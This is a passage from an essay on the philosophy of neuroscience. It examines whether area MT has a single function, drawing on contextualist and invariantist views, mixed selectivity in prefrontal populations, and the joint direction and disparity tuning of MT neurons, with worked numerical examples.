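Premises 1 to 3 imply that absolutism is false of MT. Given premise 4, holism does not follow, because an area that differs from its neighbours in what it represents has functions of its own.

Premise 1 is about what absolutists are committed to, and some of them reject it by describing functions in other terms. Premises 2 and 4 are empirical. Premise 3 is mostly empirical, because experiments can test the defences, but it also depends on where one draws the line between representing a feature and being modulated by it, which recordings alone cannot settle.

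A single exception refutes the claim that every area has one function, but it doesn't show that every area's function depends on context. Burnston defines contextualism as a claim about every area. In a short piece on the website iCog, he argues that perceptual areas are the standard examples of successful localization, so if contextualism works for them, it can work elsewhere. This is a reason to look for context-dependence in other areas, but it isn't evidence that they have it. For example, the face patch that Tsao and colleagues recorded from in monkeys might still fit a single description. Burnston accepts that different areas may need different kinds of analysis.

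### Telling areas apart without single features

Premise 4 needs support because many of the features that drive MT also drive V4. Both areas respond to some kind of motion, colour and depth. If each of these features were a basic category, the two areas would seem to have the same function, and a holist could take this as evidence against localization. Burnston instead compares the conditions under which each area responds.

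| Feature | MT | V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Direction and speed in many kinds of moving stimulus | Edges visible only through movement, and direction after adaptation |
| Colour | Only where colour helps to separate moving patterns | Surface colours, which stay the same under different lighting |
| Depth | Distance, and the tilt and slant of surfaces | Surfaces that bulge towards the viewer |

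For motion, about a third of V4 neurons become tuned to direction after the animal has adapted to a moving stimulus, and perhaps 10 to 15 per cent respond to edges that are visible only because the textures on either side move differently. MT neurons do not respond to such edges. For depth, V4 neurons are also sensitive to curvature, so they can represent a bulge, which MT neurons cannot.

One might object that this method divides the brain too finely, since almost any two neurons will respond differently in some context. Burnston replies that researchers also identify areas by their anatomy and connections, and can then compare the responses of whole groups of neurons. This makes premise 4 fairly easy to satisfy, because two areas with different inputs will probably differ in some context. That is enough for localization to be possible, since areas need only differ in what they do and need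 not each have a feature to themselves.

### More abstract descriptions

An absolutist can also try to replace a list of functions with one broader function. In 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston suggested looking for the function that underlies an area's various responses. They thought the most useful label would explain and predict how the area responds in different contexts. For example, they described a region of the fusiform gyrus that others called a reading area as specialized for integrating sensory and motor information.

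However, such a label can cover many tasks by being vague about each of them. Michael Anderson described Broca's area, which is far from the fusiform gyrus, in similar terms because it is active during imagery and the preparation of actions as well as language. If both areas have a "sensorimotor" function, a researcher can't use the label to predict which of them is more likely to respond to printed words. Similarly, one could say that MT represents "surfaces in space", which covers both motion and depth. But this description could also apply to V4, and a researcher couldn't use it to predict when MT neurons will signal depth.

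Abstract descriptions can be more informative than this. Barack discusses the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure whose neurons help direct both eye movements and attention. In both roles, the neurons may compute how valuable it would be to orient to one place rather than another. This description might be wrong, but researchers could test it, for example by checking whether the neurons respond more strongly for places that matter more to the animal. Barack finds no comparable description of MT at the right level of detail.

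### One computation in place of one feature

Other absolutists describe a function as a computation. An adding circuit in a calculator does the same thing whether the numbers are prices or distances, and an area might likewise perform one operation on whatever signals arrive. Burnston (2016), in *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function*, calls this view "computational absolutism". The view has some appeal because an area's anatomy stays much the same from one stimulus to the next. It also avoids a problem that Charles Rathkopf raised for functions defined by tasks, that the list of tasks is never complete because the next experiment may add another.

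MT is a good test because researchers have detailed mathematical models of how it processes motion. Many of these build on the motion-energy model that Edward Adelson and James Bergen published in 1985. On a plot with position across the page and time down it, a stationary bar makes a vertical line and a steadily moving bar makes a slanted one. The model detects motion with filters that have slanted stripes on this plot. Light on some stripes increases a filter's output and light on others reduces it, so the output is strongest for movement whose speed and direction match its slant.

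The output of a single filter rises and falls as the bars of a striped pattern, or grating, pass across it. Adelson and Bergen therefore used pairs of filters with the same slant but with their stripes offset by a quarter of a cycle. For a steadily moving grating, the two outputs at time t can be written as A cos ωt and A sin ωt, where ω is the rate at which the bars pass and A depends on how well the grating matches the filters. Squaring the outputs and adding them gives

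energy = (A cos ωt)² + (A sin ωt)² = A².

The result no longer depends on which part of the grating is over the filters, and is large only when the motion matches them.

Researchers generally treat this as a model of V1, and models of MT take its outputs as input. In Eero Simoncelli and David Heeger's 1998 model, each MT unit adds up motion-energy signals, and the model then divides the unit's response by the total activity of the population, an operation called normalization. Steven Nowlan and Terrence Sejnowski's model also uses normalization but divides MT into two networks. One estimates the velocity in each small region, and the other selects the regions where the evidence is best.

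Bart Krekelberg and Thomas Albright tested such models in 2005 with an illusion called reverse-phi. When a grating moves to the right in small steps, people and monkeys see it move to the right. If the light and dark bars also swap at each step, they see it move to the left. The direction preferences of MT neurons reversed too. For example, a neuron that responded to ordinary motion at 315 degrees responded somewhat less strongly to reversed-contrast steps at 135 degrees, the opposite direction. The motion-energy approach can explain this, because swapping the bars moves most of the motion energy to the opposite direction.

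The way the neurons combined signals was harder to explain. Krekelberg and Albright broke the stimuli down into six simple wave patterns, called Fourier components, and showed these to the monkeys separately and together. When two components were shown together, sometimes one determined the whole response, and sometimes the neuron roughly averaged the two. These responses did not fit the standard models, in which a neuron adds up the energy in its preferred direction and subtracts the energy in the opposite direction.

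They proposed a competition model in which each component both excites and inhibits the neuron. In a simplified version, the neuron's response is total excitation divided by total inhibition, and its baseline is 1. Suppose component A has an excitation of 40 and an inhibition of 50, while component B has 4 and 5. Each gives 0.8 when shown alone. Component C has an excitation of 15 and an inhibition of 10. A and C together give 55/60, or about 0.92, which is below baseline, while B and C give 19/15, or about 1.27, which is above it. Two components that look identical when tested alone can therefore have opposite effects in combination. The competition model fitted the recordings better than the alternatives, including Simoncelli and Heeger's.

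Burnston draws two arguments from this research, the first about the level of description. The models that explain particular results differ, and none covers everything MT does. Describing MT by something the models share, such as that it "computes motion energy", does not distinguish it from V1, which does this too. Normalization is even more general. Some researchers think it may be a "canonical computation" that occurs throughout the cortex, in which case it cannot be used to distinguish one area from another.

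The other argument is that a single computation may not predict how neurons respond in new contexts. Krekelberg and Albright used only six components and thought that researchers would need many more to find a common pattern in how MT neurons combine them. In 2011, Shinji Nishimoto and Jack Gallant collected much broader data. They recorded from MT while monkeys watched films of natural scenes with extra moving objects, and fitted a normalization model to the responses. But the films were flat and black and white, so the model could not predict how the same neurons respond to depth. To extend it, researchers would have to record responses to depth and add them to the model, even though a single computation was supposed to make studying new contexts unnecessary.

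The argument about prediction is convincing against the claim that computational descriptions already provide what absolutists want, but less convincing as a case that no single computation exists. Researchers might one day find that MT combines motion and depth signals by one rule, with different weights for different inputs. A computational absolutist could then say that the films revealed only some of the weights. Such a rule could even distinguish MT from V1 if it specified the inputs and weights. But the description would then have to include the features that MT receives and how it responds to their combinations, so MT would perform a single computation without representing a single feature.

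### Generalization and prediction

The main objection to contextualism is that it leaves researchers without the predictions that make absolutism attractive. If what MT will do next always depends on context, knowing its function seems to be of little help. Philosophers of language have a similar dispute. Charles Travis imagined someone saying "the leaves are green" about a maple whose red leaves have been painted green. The sentence seems true if said to a photographer looking for green things, and false if said to a botanist. Opponents of this kind of contextualism worry that a theory that allows such variation will have no general truths left to state.

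Burnston replies that a generalization can be useful without being universal. A contextualist can still say that MT represents motion in moving dots, moving bars and many other stimuli. For new contexts, he proposes what he calls the minimal hypothesis, which is that researchers should first assume an area will perform a function they already know about, if it does anything at all. They should then test whether this is enough to explain the area's responses, and add a new function only if it is not.

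MT, for example, had a reputation for being colour-blind, but anatomical and behavioural evidence suggested that colour might affect the perception of motion. In 1994, Karen Dobkins and Albright tested MT neurons with moving coloured gratings. They could explain the responses by differences in brightness and the borders between colours, without supposing that the neurons distinguished one colour from another.

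In 1998, Dobkins, Gene Stoner and Albright used two overlapping gratings, which can look like a single moving plaid or like two patterns sliding over each other. People saw one or the other depending on how colour and brightness were paired in the gratings. MT neurons tended to signal the motion of a single plaid when bars of the same colour matched in brightness, and separate motions when they did not. Borders could not explain the difference, so Burnston adds to his description of MT that it uses the identity of colours when this helps to separate moving patterns. But MT may still be representing motion here, with colour as a cue, so depth remains the better evidence against absolutism.

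This reply shows that contextualists can do systematic research, but it offers less than absolutists wanted. With the minimal hypothesis, researchers have a definite first guess and know when to abandon it, but they don't know in advance which contexts will prove it wrong. An open list of functions could also fit almost any result, although experiments can refute each entry. Burnston accepts these limits on the grounds that if MT's function really varies, no true description of it could be universal.

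### A middle position

Barack thinks both sides overlook a distinction between having a function and performing it. Invariantists hold that a part's functions stay the same in every context but, unlike absolutists, can allow a part to have more than one. Barack borrows the terms "competence" and "performance" from linguistics, where a person who makes a mistake in a sentence still knows the language. Similarly, when nothing moves, MT cannot signal the direction of motion but keeps the capacity to do so. On this view, MT is always competent to signal both motion and depth, and the context affects which it signals.

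Burnston had considered and rejected a version of this proposal. He argued that we assign functions to explain what an area contributes to perception and behaviour, and that MT contributes different things on different occasions. Barack answers that neuroscientists want to explain more than single occasions. They make general claims about MT's capacities, which allow for times when it fails or has nothing to respond to. Barack appeals to evolution, development, learning and the brain's control processes to distinguish a capacity from a lucky success. Each of these can give a part a function that it sometimes fails to perform.

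The nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that is involved in both desire and dread, is a harder case. In 2008, Sheila Reynolds and Kent Berridge injected this region in rats with a drug that disrupts excitatory signals, then placed the rats in either a quiet, home-like setting or a bright one with loud music. At many sites between the front and back of the region, the drug made rats eat and drink in the quiet setting and behave fearfully in the noisy one. If a site has all its functions in every context, each of these sites seems to have two opposite functions, producing desire and producing dread.

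Barack resolves this by separating two contexts. The part-context is the situation the site is in now, and the function-context is the situation in which it would perform the function. A site in the middle of the region has the function of producing desire in the quiet setting, even while the rat is in the noisy setting, but does not have the function of producing desire in the noisy setting. Both statements are true wherever the rat is, so the site's functions are constant and do not contradict each other.

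Put this way, Barack's position is close to Burnston's. Both accept that MT signals different features at different times, and both would describe it with a list that pairs functions with contexts. Barack's list is a fixed set of capacities, but it contains more than one, so his argument does not restore the claim that MT represents only one feature. They disagree mostly about whether "function" should refer to what an area can do or to what it is doing.

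Barack also accepts that a part can lose its capacities. A stroke can remove them, and so could a change in the network the part belongs to. For example, the superior colliculus could no longer help direct eye movements if joining the brain's attention network somehow cut it off from the nerves that move the eyes. Barack thinks experiments are needed to find out which real changes of context have such effects.

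## The view that populations, not single units, carry features

Supporters of the population view think that the joint activity of many neurons carries a feature, even if none of those neurons is tuned to that feature alone. They think it is often wrong to start by asking what a given neuron or area represents. Absolutists and contextualists both start with that question, although they disagree about how many features an area represents.

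The population view is compatible with specialised areas if all the neurons in an area carry the same feature, as in the models of motion judgements in MT. The stronger version is that the same neurons carry several features at once, each along its own direction in the space of their activity.

### Two features in two neurons

Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, illustrate the stronger version with two neurons that each respond to two features of the world, X and Y:

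n₁ = (X + Y)/2 and n₂ = (X − Y)/2.

Let X be the strength of rightward motion and Y the nearness of an object, each on an arbitrary scale. The responses n₁ and n₂ are changes from each neuron's resting rate, so they can be negative.

| X | Y | n₁ | n₂ | n₁ + n₂ | n₁ − n₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | −3 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The first neuron gives the same response in the top two rows, although both features differ. The second gives the same response in the top and bottom rows. But the sum of the two responses is always X, and the difference is always Y.

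If X rises by 2, both responses rise by 1, and the point that represents the pair's activity moves along the direction (1, 1). If Y rises by 2, n₁ rises by 1 and n₂ falls by 1, so the point moves along (1, −1). These feature directions are at right angles, so changing Y does not affect the sum of the two responses. A later neuron could recover X by weighting both inputs equally, and another could recover Y if the first input excited it and the second inhibited it.

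Hacohen and Vishne write that neither neuron tracks X or Y in isolation. This is true if a neuron tracks a feature only when its response determines the feature's value. But if X and Y vary independently, a high n₁ makes a high X more likely, so each neuron alone usually gives partial information about both features.

A defender of one feature per neuron could also say that the first neuron represents the average of X and Y, which it signals perfectly. The equations can't rule this out, because they work equally well in either direction. To choose between the two descriptions, one needs to know which quantities the rest of the brain extracts.

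The example has as many neurons as features, so it isn't superposition, in which a network layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons can respond to several features simply because perpendicular feature directions don't line up with the neurons' axes.

### Moving coloured dots

Hacohen and Vishne's main example from real brains comes from *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013). Two macaques, A and F, watched a patch of red and green dots for 750 milliseconds. Some of the dots moved together to the left or right while the rest moved at random, and the balance of red and green varied from trial to trial. A marker on the screen indicated whether to report the main direction or the main colour, and the monkey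 answered by moving its eyes to one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers on different trials. The monkeys' choices depended mostly on the relevant feature and slightly on the irrelevant one.

The researchers analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-units in and around the frontal eye field, part of the prefrontal cortex. A typical neuron responded to a mixture of motion, colour, the current task and the monkey's upcoming choice. Some units responded to only one of these variables, but they belonged to a continuous range that included almost every combination, rather than to a separate group.

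Mante and colleagues looked for order in the population by estimating how strongly each unit's firing rate depended on choice, motion, colour and task. For each variable, the list of these strengths, one per unit, is a direction in activity space. They reduced noise by keeping only the 12 patterns of activity that accounted for most of the variation, then adjusted the four directions to be at right angles to each other.

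When the dots appeared, the population's activity moved gradually along the choice direction, towards the end that corresponded to the target the monkey would choose. At the same time, it moved along the motion direction by an amount that depended on how many dots moved together, and along the colour direction by an amount that depended on the colour balance. The motion and colour directions stayed much the same whichever feature the monkey had to report. Strong motion shifted the activity further when it was irrelevant than moderate motion did when it was relevant, yet the strong, irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the choice.

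Three details of the method limit what one can conclude. The analysis partly creates the right angles, so the finding is that the original patterns were different enough to separate. In monkey F, the patterns for colour and choice were too similar to separate, so the evidence for distinct motion, colour and choice directions comes from monkey A. The researchers also recorded most of the units in different sessions, so each point in their activity space combines average responses from many days and may not exactly match the state of either monkey's brain on any one trial.

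Mante and colleagues then trained an artificial network on a similar task to find out how one population could use motion on some trials and ignore it on others. The network developed a row of nearly stable states along the choice direction. A brief pulse of motion or colour pushed the activity off this row, and the network's connections brought it back. In the motion task, the activity returned to a point further along the row after a motion pulse, but close to where it had started after a colour pulse. The same inputs had the reverse effects in the colour task because the activity returned to the row by a different path.

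If the prefrontal cortex works like this, context can change how the brain uses a feature without changing how it represents that feature. However, the recordings also fit another explanation. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) found two models that matched prefrontal responses equally well. In one, the internal dynamics changed with context, and in the other, the inputs did. Mante and colleagues had found no consistent change of the second kind in the firing rates of monkey A's area MT, but the second model requires only subtle changes.

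Giving each variable a single direction is also a simplification. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that the prefrontal cortex uses several dimensions for the context, the decision and the sensory information, and that its activity begins to rotate through them later in the trial. In the original analysis, the motion and colour signals seemed to fade before the dots disappeared. Hacohen and Vishne attribute this to the analysis tracking only one direction per feature, while the information was still available in other directions.

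### Linear and nonlinear mixing

A neuron mixes two variables linearly if its response is a weighted sum of them. Changing one variable then has the same effect whatever the value of the other, as in Hacohen and Vishne's two neurons. In nonlinear mixing, the effect of one variable depends on the other. For example, a neuron might fire only for dots that are both near and moving right.

The difference affects what a later neuron can do with the signals. Researchers often model a later neuron as a linear readout, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Let X be 1 for rightward motion and 0 for leftward, and let Y be 1 for near and 0 for far. A yes-or-no function assigns an output to each of the four combinations of direction and depth, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions.

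If all the inputs are linear mixtures of X and Y, the readout can only compare some weighted sum aX + bY with a threshold t. This is enough for 14 of the 16 functions:

- two give the same answer to everything;
- four depend on one variable, such as "is it moving right?";
- four say yes to just one combination;
- four say yes to all but one combination.

The remaining two functions are whether X and Y differ and whether they match. To output yes only when they differ, the readout needs a > t for right and far, b > t for left and near, and t ≥ 0 to output no for left and far. But then a + b > 2t ≥ t, so it wrongly outputs yes for right and near too. The same argument with the inequalities reversed rules out the matching function.

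An animal might need such a function to see which way a transparent drum covered in dots is turning, because the answer depends on the combination of a dot's direction and its depth. If the near dots move left and the far dots move right, the drum is turning one way. If both directions are reversed, it is turning the other way.

A third neuron that responds to the product of the variables, n₃ = XY, solves the problem.

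| Dots | X | Y | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | 2n₁ − 2n₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, far | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Left, near | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, near | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the sum in the last column gives the right answer for all four combinations. The readout now has three weights and a threshold to adjust, which is enough to produce all 16 functions.

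Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, explain the improvement geometrically. The responses of the first two neurons put the four combinations at the corners of a flat square, and no straight cut can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. The third neuron lifts one corner out of the plane, so the four points form a tetrahedron, which a flat cut can divide in any way. Linear mixing doesn't provide this benefit, because one neuron for X and another for Y would also allow 14 functions.

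Some real tasks have this structure. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, animals had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to decide whether to turn left or right for a reward. The study found neurons that mixed memory and vision nonlinearly, often by responding to a single type of trial, and a fairly small number of these cells represented the reward's direction accurately. The animals also needed activity in a network of visual, parietal and retrosplenial areas to perform the task well.

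*New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, a review of single-neuron recordings, reports that researchers have rarely found purely linear mixing. Mante and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because their linear regression picks out the linear part of a neuron's response even if the neuron also mixes variables nonlinearly.

### Counting dimensions in the prefrontal cortex

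Also in 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues estimated how much nonlinear mixing adds in real neurons. They analysed 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the other three. The monkeys then either recognised the sequence or recalled it by looking at the objects in the right order. The 12 possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions.

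A population's dimensionality is the number of independent directions needed to locate its average responses to all the conditions. By the researchers' convention, the maximum equals the number of conditions, here 24. Noise makes dimensionality hard to measure directly, because random fluctuations can look like extra dimensions. Rigotti and colleagues instead estimated how many yes-or-no functions of the 24 conditions a linear readout could compute reliably on trials it had not been trained on. If this number is N, the estimated dimensionality is

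d = log₂ N.

During the delay after the second object, the estimated number of dimensions levelled off near the maximum of 24, which corresponds to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, functions. Simulated neurons with the same amount of noise, each responding to only one variable, gave fewer than eight dimensions and so fewer than 256 functions.

To estimate the result for populations larger than the 237 neurons they had recorded, the researchers created extra neurons by taking a real neuron's responses and swapping the object labels. For example, a real neuron's response to object A could become a new neuron's response to object B. This method assumes that unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones except in which objects they prefer. The researchers checked that the method did not add artificial dimensions, but they could not check whether the assumption was true. They also combined neurons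 recorded at different times, which removes any tendency of the neurons to fluctuate together, although this seemed to have little effect on how well they could decode the variables.

The population could carry a variable even when its neurons did not seem to respond to it. When the researchers altered the data so that each neuron had the same average response in both tasks, a linear readout could still distinguish the tasks better than chance, because the responses to particular combinations of objects and task still differed.

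Dimensionality was also related to the monkeys' performance. In the recall task, it was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials, even though the researchers could decode both objects just as accurately. The drop came from the nonlinear part of the neurons' responses. This suggests that the monkeys had remembered the objects but had lost the combinations needed to act on them. The researchers did not reduce dimensionality to see whether mistakes followed, so something else, such as a lapse in attention, could have caused both the drop and the errors.

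### The benefits and costs of mixing

Fusi and colleagues argue that the main benefit of mixed tuning is flexibility. If a population represents combinations of variables, an animal can learn a new task by changing the connections to a readout, without changing the population. The advantage grows with the number of values each variable can take. For two variables with k values each, the activity of a population of single-feature neurons has at most 2k − 1 dimensions, while nonlinear mixing allows up to k² (19 versus 100 when k = 10).

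About 40 per cent of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons respond during a demanding task that a monkey has learned. If each of these neurons had only one function, the monkey would run out of prefrontal neurons after learning two or three tasks.

This flexibility makes it harder for an animal to generalize. Suppose it learns to tell right from left using only near dots. A readout of n₁ + n₂ will also work for far dots, because depth does not affect the sum. But if each of four neurons responds to a single combination of direction and depth, the readout learns weights for only the two near combinations and cannot tell the direction of far dots. Fusi and colleagues therefore think the brain has to remove irrelevant variation while keeping the relevant variables in a high-dimensional form. They accept that specialised neurons are best for a task that depends on one variable. Noise is another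 limit, since large fluctuations can make conditions hard to distinguish however many dimensions separate their averages.

*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues on theoretical grounds that mixed codes represent information more reliably and efficiently whatever the task, even without a linear readout. The researchers tested this with recordings from the lateral intraparietal area, where neurons encoded two features that were unrelated in the monkeys' task. If mixing is useful only for complex decisions, it should be less common when the animal has no reason to combine the variables. The researchers present the recordings as evidence that the brain also uses mixed codes for reliability.

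Miller and Fusi (2013) suggested that strict specialisation may be the exception in the cortex, found mostly in primary sensory and motor areas or for especially important information such as faces. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* partly supports this, as it found that neurons fell into distinct categories in only a few regions, all in primary sensory areas. In every region, however, linear readouts could separate almost as many groupings of the conditions as possible, so populations with distinct categories of neurons could still support many different readouts.

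Some of the conflict between these findings and the evidence for specialised neurons may come from how researchers describe the neural code. In *Clarifying and reconciling different perspectives on the structure of the neural code*, Khosla, Benna and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers define terms such as "mixed selectivity" and "modularity" inconsistently, and that some describe the tuning of single neurons while others describe the geometry of populations. Their group includes Fusi and also Kanwisher, whose work on the fusiform face area is among the best-known evidence for specialisation. A population with many face neurons could still have a high-dimensional geometry, so evidence for one does not necessarily count against the other.

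### Several contents in one neural state

Many philosophers think that facts about the brain and its surroundings determine what a neural state represents, regardless of researchers' interests. Hacohen and Vishne use the population view to argue that this position, called naturalism about content, cannot be true of the representations neuroscientists describe. Their argument relies on "content multiplicity", in which one neural state represents several different things, as the prefrontal population in Mante and colleagues' experiment seems to represent both motion and colour.

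Their argument depends on representation being exclusive, meaning that a state that represents X represents only X. They support this by considering mistakes. A neural state that occurs in response to green dots moving left is wrong if it represents red, but right if it represents "red or moving left". One representation cannot be both right and wrong about the same dots, so the two contents must be different.

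Hacohen and Vishne compare representation to legal marriage. Where the law allows only one spouse, a person can have two only if the marriages are valid in different countries. Similarly, they say, a neural state can have two contents only relative to two different factors, such as different feature directions or parts of the task. But both factors exist in nature, and nothing in nature selects one over the other. On their account, researchers make that selection when they focus on motion in one analysis and colour in another, so researchers' interests partly determine the content.

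One response is that the two contents have different carriers. In the two-neuron example, the sum represents X and the difference represents Y. A later neuron that gives both inputs equal weight responds to the sum and is unaffected by the difference. If the sum and difference are separate carriers, each has only one content, which is consistent with exclusivity.

Hacohen and Vishne instead say that the whole population carries both features, since both neurons contribute to each. Burnston (2021) likewise argues that population responses are so complex that researchers cannot assign different contents to parts of a system that are distinct in space and time. This is a good reason not to divide the population into a motion group and a colour group, but it does not apply to directions in activity space, which are not parts distinct in space and time.

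Researchers' choices affect which directions they find. Mante and colleagues found the direction for motion by looking for activity that varied with the motion on the screen. The philosophers Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies argue more generally that neuroscientists cannot identify what carries a content without first assuming what the content is. *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* accepts that a theorist has to look for an experimental variable, such as a feature of the stimulus. But needing to choose a variable to find a direction does not mean that the choice creates the direction.

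### Whether later use can fix the content

Naturalists can also say that what a state represents depends on how later parts of the brain use it. Suppose one circuit uses n₁ + n₂ to make the eyes follow a moving object, and another uses n₁ − n₂ to control how far the hand reaches. The activity would then represent motion for the first circuit and depth for the second. That would also be a reason to deny that the first neuron represents the average of X and Y, because neither circuit uses n₁ by itself.

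Hacohen and Vishne reply that this doesn't solve the problem, since the brain contains both circuits and nothing in nature justifies considering one without the other. But a fact can be relative to something without anyone choosing to focus on it. In their example, each marriage is valid under one country's law even if nobody is thinking about that country. Likewise, the eye-movement circuit uses the sum whether or not a researcher considers the reaching circuit. So "represents motion for this circuit" and "represents depth for that circuit" can both be true.

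They also argue that if the two countries merged, neither marriage would remain valid. But the circuits have not merged, because each still uses a different quantity. Their argument is more convincing against naturalists who claim that a state has a single content regardless of what uses it. Other philosophers defend naturalism through particular cases. In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) responds to Frances Egan's argument that content must be both naturalistic and essential to the explanation in order to explain anything. Heemskerk presents a case study from neuroscience in which content is both.

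Later use is harder to establish in real brains. When Mante and colleagues' monkeys had to report colour, strong motion still moved the population's activity along the motion direction but barely affected their choices. The population hardly represented motion on those trials if only current use counts, but it represented motion throughout if it is enough that the brain can use the signal when the task changes. Researchers have to choose between these standards, so their interests play some role, but their choice affects only what they mean by "represent", not what the activity does.

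Under either standard, recordings alone are not enough. A direct test would change activity along the motion direction, without changing it along the colour or choice directions, and see whether judgements of motion change. Mante and colleagues could send separate pulses of motion and colour into their artificial network, but not into a brain. Microstimulation, which passes a small current through an electrode, activates neurons that are close together, so it can target one feature most easily where neighbouring neurons have similar tuning, as in area MT.

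## Do neurons in area MT carry depth as well as motion?

In macaques, most MT neurons change their firing with both the direction of motion and binocular disparity, a cue to depth. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* (DeAngelis and Newsome, 2004) describes the vast majority as selective for direction. Burnston cites a 2003 study by DeAngelis and Uka that found significant disparity tuning in 93 per cent of MT neurons. But according to Born and Bradley, disparity tuning is rare in owl monkeys, the animals in which Allman and Kaas discovered the area.

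### Two maps in one area

Neighbouring MT neurons tend to have similar preferences. In 1984, Albright and colleagues pushed electrodes through MT at a slant and found that the preferred direction of motion usually changed smoothly from one neuron to the next. Sometimes it jumped, and jumps of 180 degrees were more common than expected by chance. They proposed that columns of neurons with gradually changing preferences run beside columns that prefer opposite directions.

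MT also has columns for disparity. Neurons in some patches are strongly tuned to disparity, and their preferred disparity changes smoothly across each patch. Patches with weak disparity tuning lie between them. Burnston reports no significant relationship between the layouts of the disparity and direction maps, and no correlation between a neuron's preferred disparity and its preferred direction. Knowing that a neuron prefers upward motion therefore doesn't help predict whether it prefers near or far.

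DeAngelis and Newsome checked whether MT contains separate motion and depth specialists, in which case neurons strongly tuned to one feature should be weakly tuned to the other. In 571 multi-unit recordings, 162 from one monkey and 409 from three others, they scored how strongly the response varied with direction and how strongly it varied with disparity. The correlation between the two scores was 0.09, which they judged not statistically significant. Either score therefore accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the other (r² ≈ 0.008). Disparity tuning was also nearly uncorrelated with the width of direction tuning (r = 0.07). They cite an earlier sample of 501 single neurons with a similar lack of correlation.

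### Separable tuning

A neuron has joint tuning if its firing depends on two features. Its joint tuning is separable if one can write the response as a function of the first feature multiplied by a function of the second:

response = f(direction) × g(disparity).

Suppose a neuron fires at up to 60 spikes per second. Let f be 60 for upward motion, 30 for motion 45 degrees from upward and 15 for motion 90 degrees from upward. Let g be 1 for near dots, 0.5 for dots at the same distance as the point of gaze and 0.25 for far dots.

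| Direction of motion | Near | At gaze distance | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| 45° from up | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 90° from up | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

A rate of 15 spikes per second appears three times in the table, but it fits five different stimuli because matching directions to the left and right of upward give the same rate. The five are upward motion at the far depth, two directions at gaze distance, and two directions at the near depth. A later neuron with only this input could not tell them apart.

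The neuron prefers upward motion at every depth, and turning the motion by 45 degrees always halves its firing. An experimenter could therefore measure the direction tuning curve at one disparity and scale it to predict the curves at other disparities. The mixing is still nonlinear, because the same turn reduces the rate by 30 spikes per second for near dots and by 7.5 for far ones.

Separable tuning makes it easy to recover one feature from a pair of neurons. If two neurons have the same disparity tuning but prefer different directions, dividing one response by the other cancels g and leaves f₁/f₂, which depends only on direction. This would not work for a neuron that preferred leftward motion when the dots were near and rightward motion when they were far.

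Smolyanskaya, Ruff and Born (2013), in *Joint tuning for direction of motion and binocular disparity in macaque MT*, concluded that the joint tuning is largely separable. Consistent with this, *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* states that neurons whose preferred direction reverses between near and far disparities first appear in MST, which receives input from MT.

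Tuning can look separable or not depending on the stimuli and how researchers describe them. Zaharia, Goris and colleagues (2019) studied this for motion alone in *Compound Stimuli Reveal the Structure of Visual Motion Selectivity in Macaque MT*. Researchers can describe a moving grating by how fine its bars are and either how many pass each second or how fast they move. A neuron that prefers the same speed at every bar width has separable tuning for width and speed, but not for width and bars per second. With single gratings, models based on the two descriptions fitted most MT neurons equally well. When the researchers showed two gratings at once, the model based on speed and direction tended to fit better, especially for neurons that respond to the motion of a whole pattern. A richer set of stimuli might also reveal interactions between direction and disparity that simpler ones miss.

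### Joint tuning before MT

Some of this mixing begins in V1. In *The Integration of Multiple Stimulus Features by V1 Neurons*, Grunewald and Skoumbourdis (2004) tested V1 neurons with every combination of eight directions and nine disparities. About 80 per cent of the neurons were jointly tuned for disparity and either orientation or direction, and their tuning was always separable. This figure includes neurons that combine disparity with orientation, so it overstates how many combine depth with motion.

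Born and Bradley note that V1's main inputs to MT are strongly selective for direction, and that such V1 cells also tend to be highly selective for disparity. MT might therefore inherit both kinds of tuning from V1. Other V1 signals reach MT indirectly, through V2 and V3. In *Integrating motion and depth via parallel pathways*, Ponce, Lomber and Born temporarily inactivated this indirect route while recording from MT, and found that disparity tuning was impaired more than direction tuning. This suggests that the two signals reach the same MT neurons partly by different paths.

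One of Burnston's conditions for explicit information is that it must differ from what is available in other areas. MT's disparity signals would fail this condition if MT only passed on V1's signals. Manning, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Transformations of sensory information in the brain suggest changing criteria for optimality*, found that MT's signals do differ from V1's. They compared the disparity tuning curves of 388 neurons in V1, 441 in V2 and 178 in MT with the disparities that people encounter while walking outdoors or making a sandwich. Most of these disparities are close to zero.

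For each area, the researchers calculated Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the neurons' responses distinguish each disparity from similar ones. They then found the exponent n that best fitted the relationship

Fisher information ∝ pⁿ,

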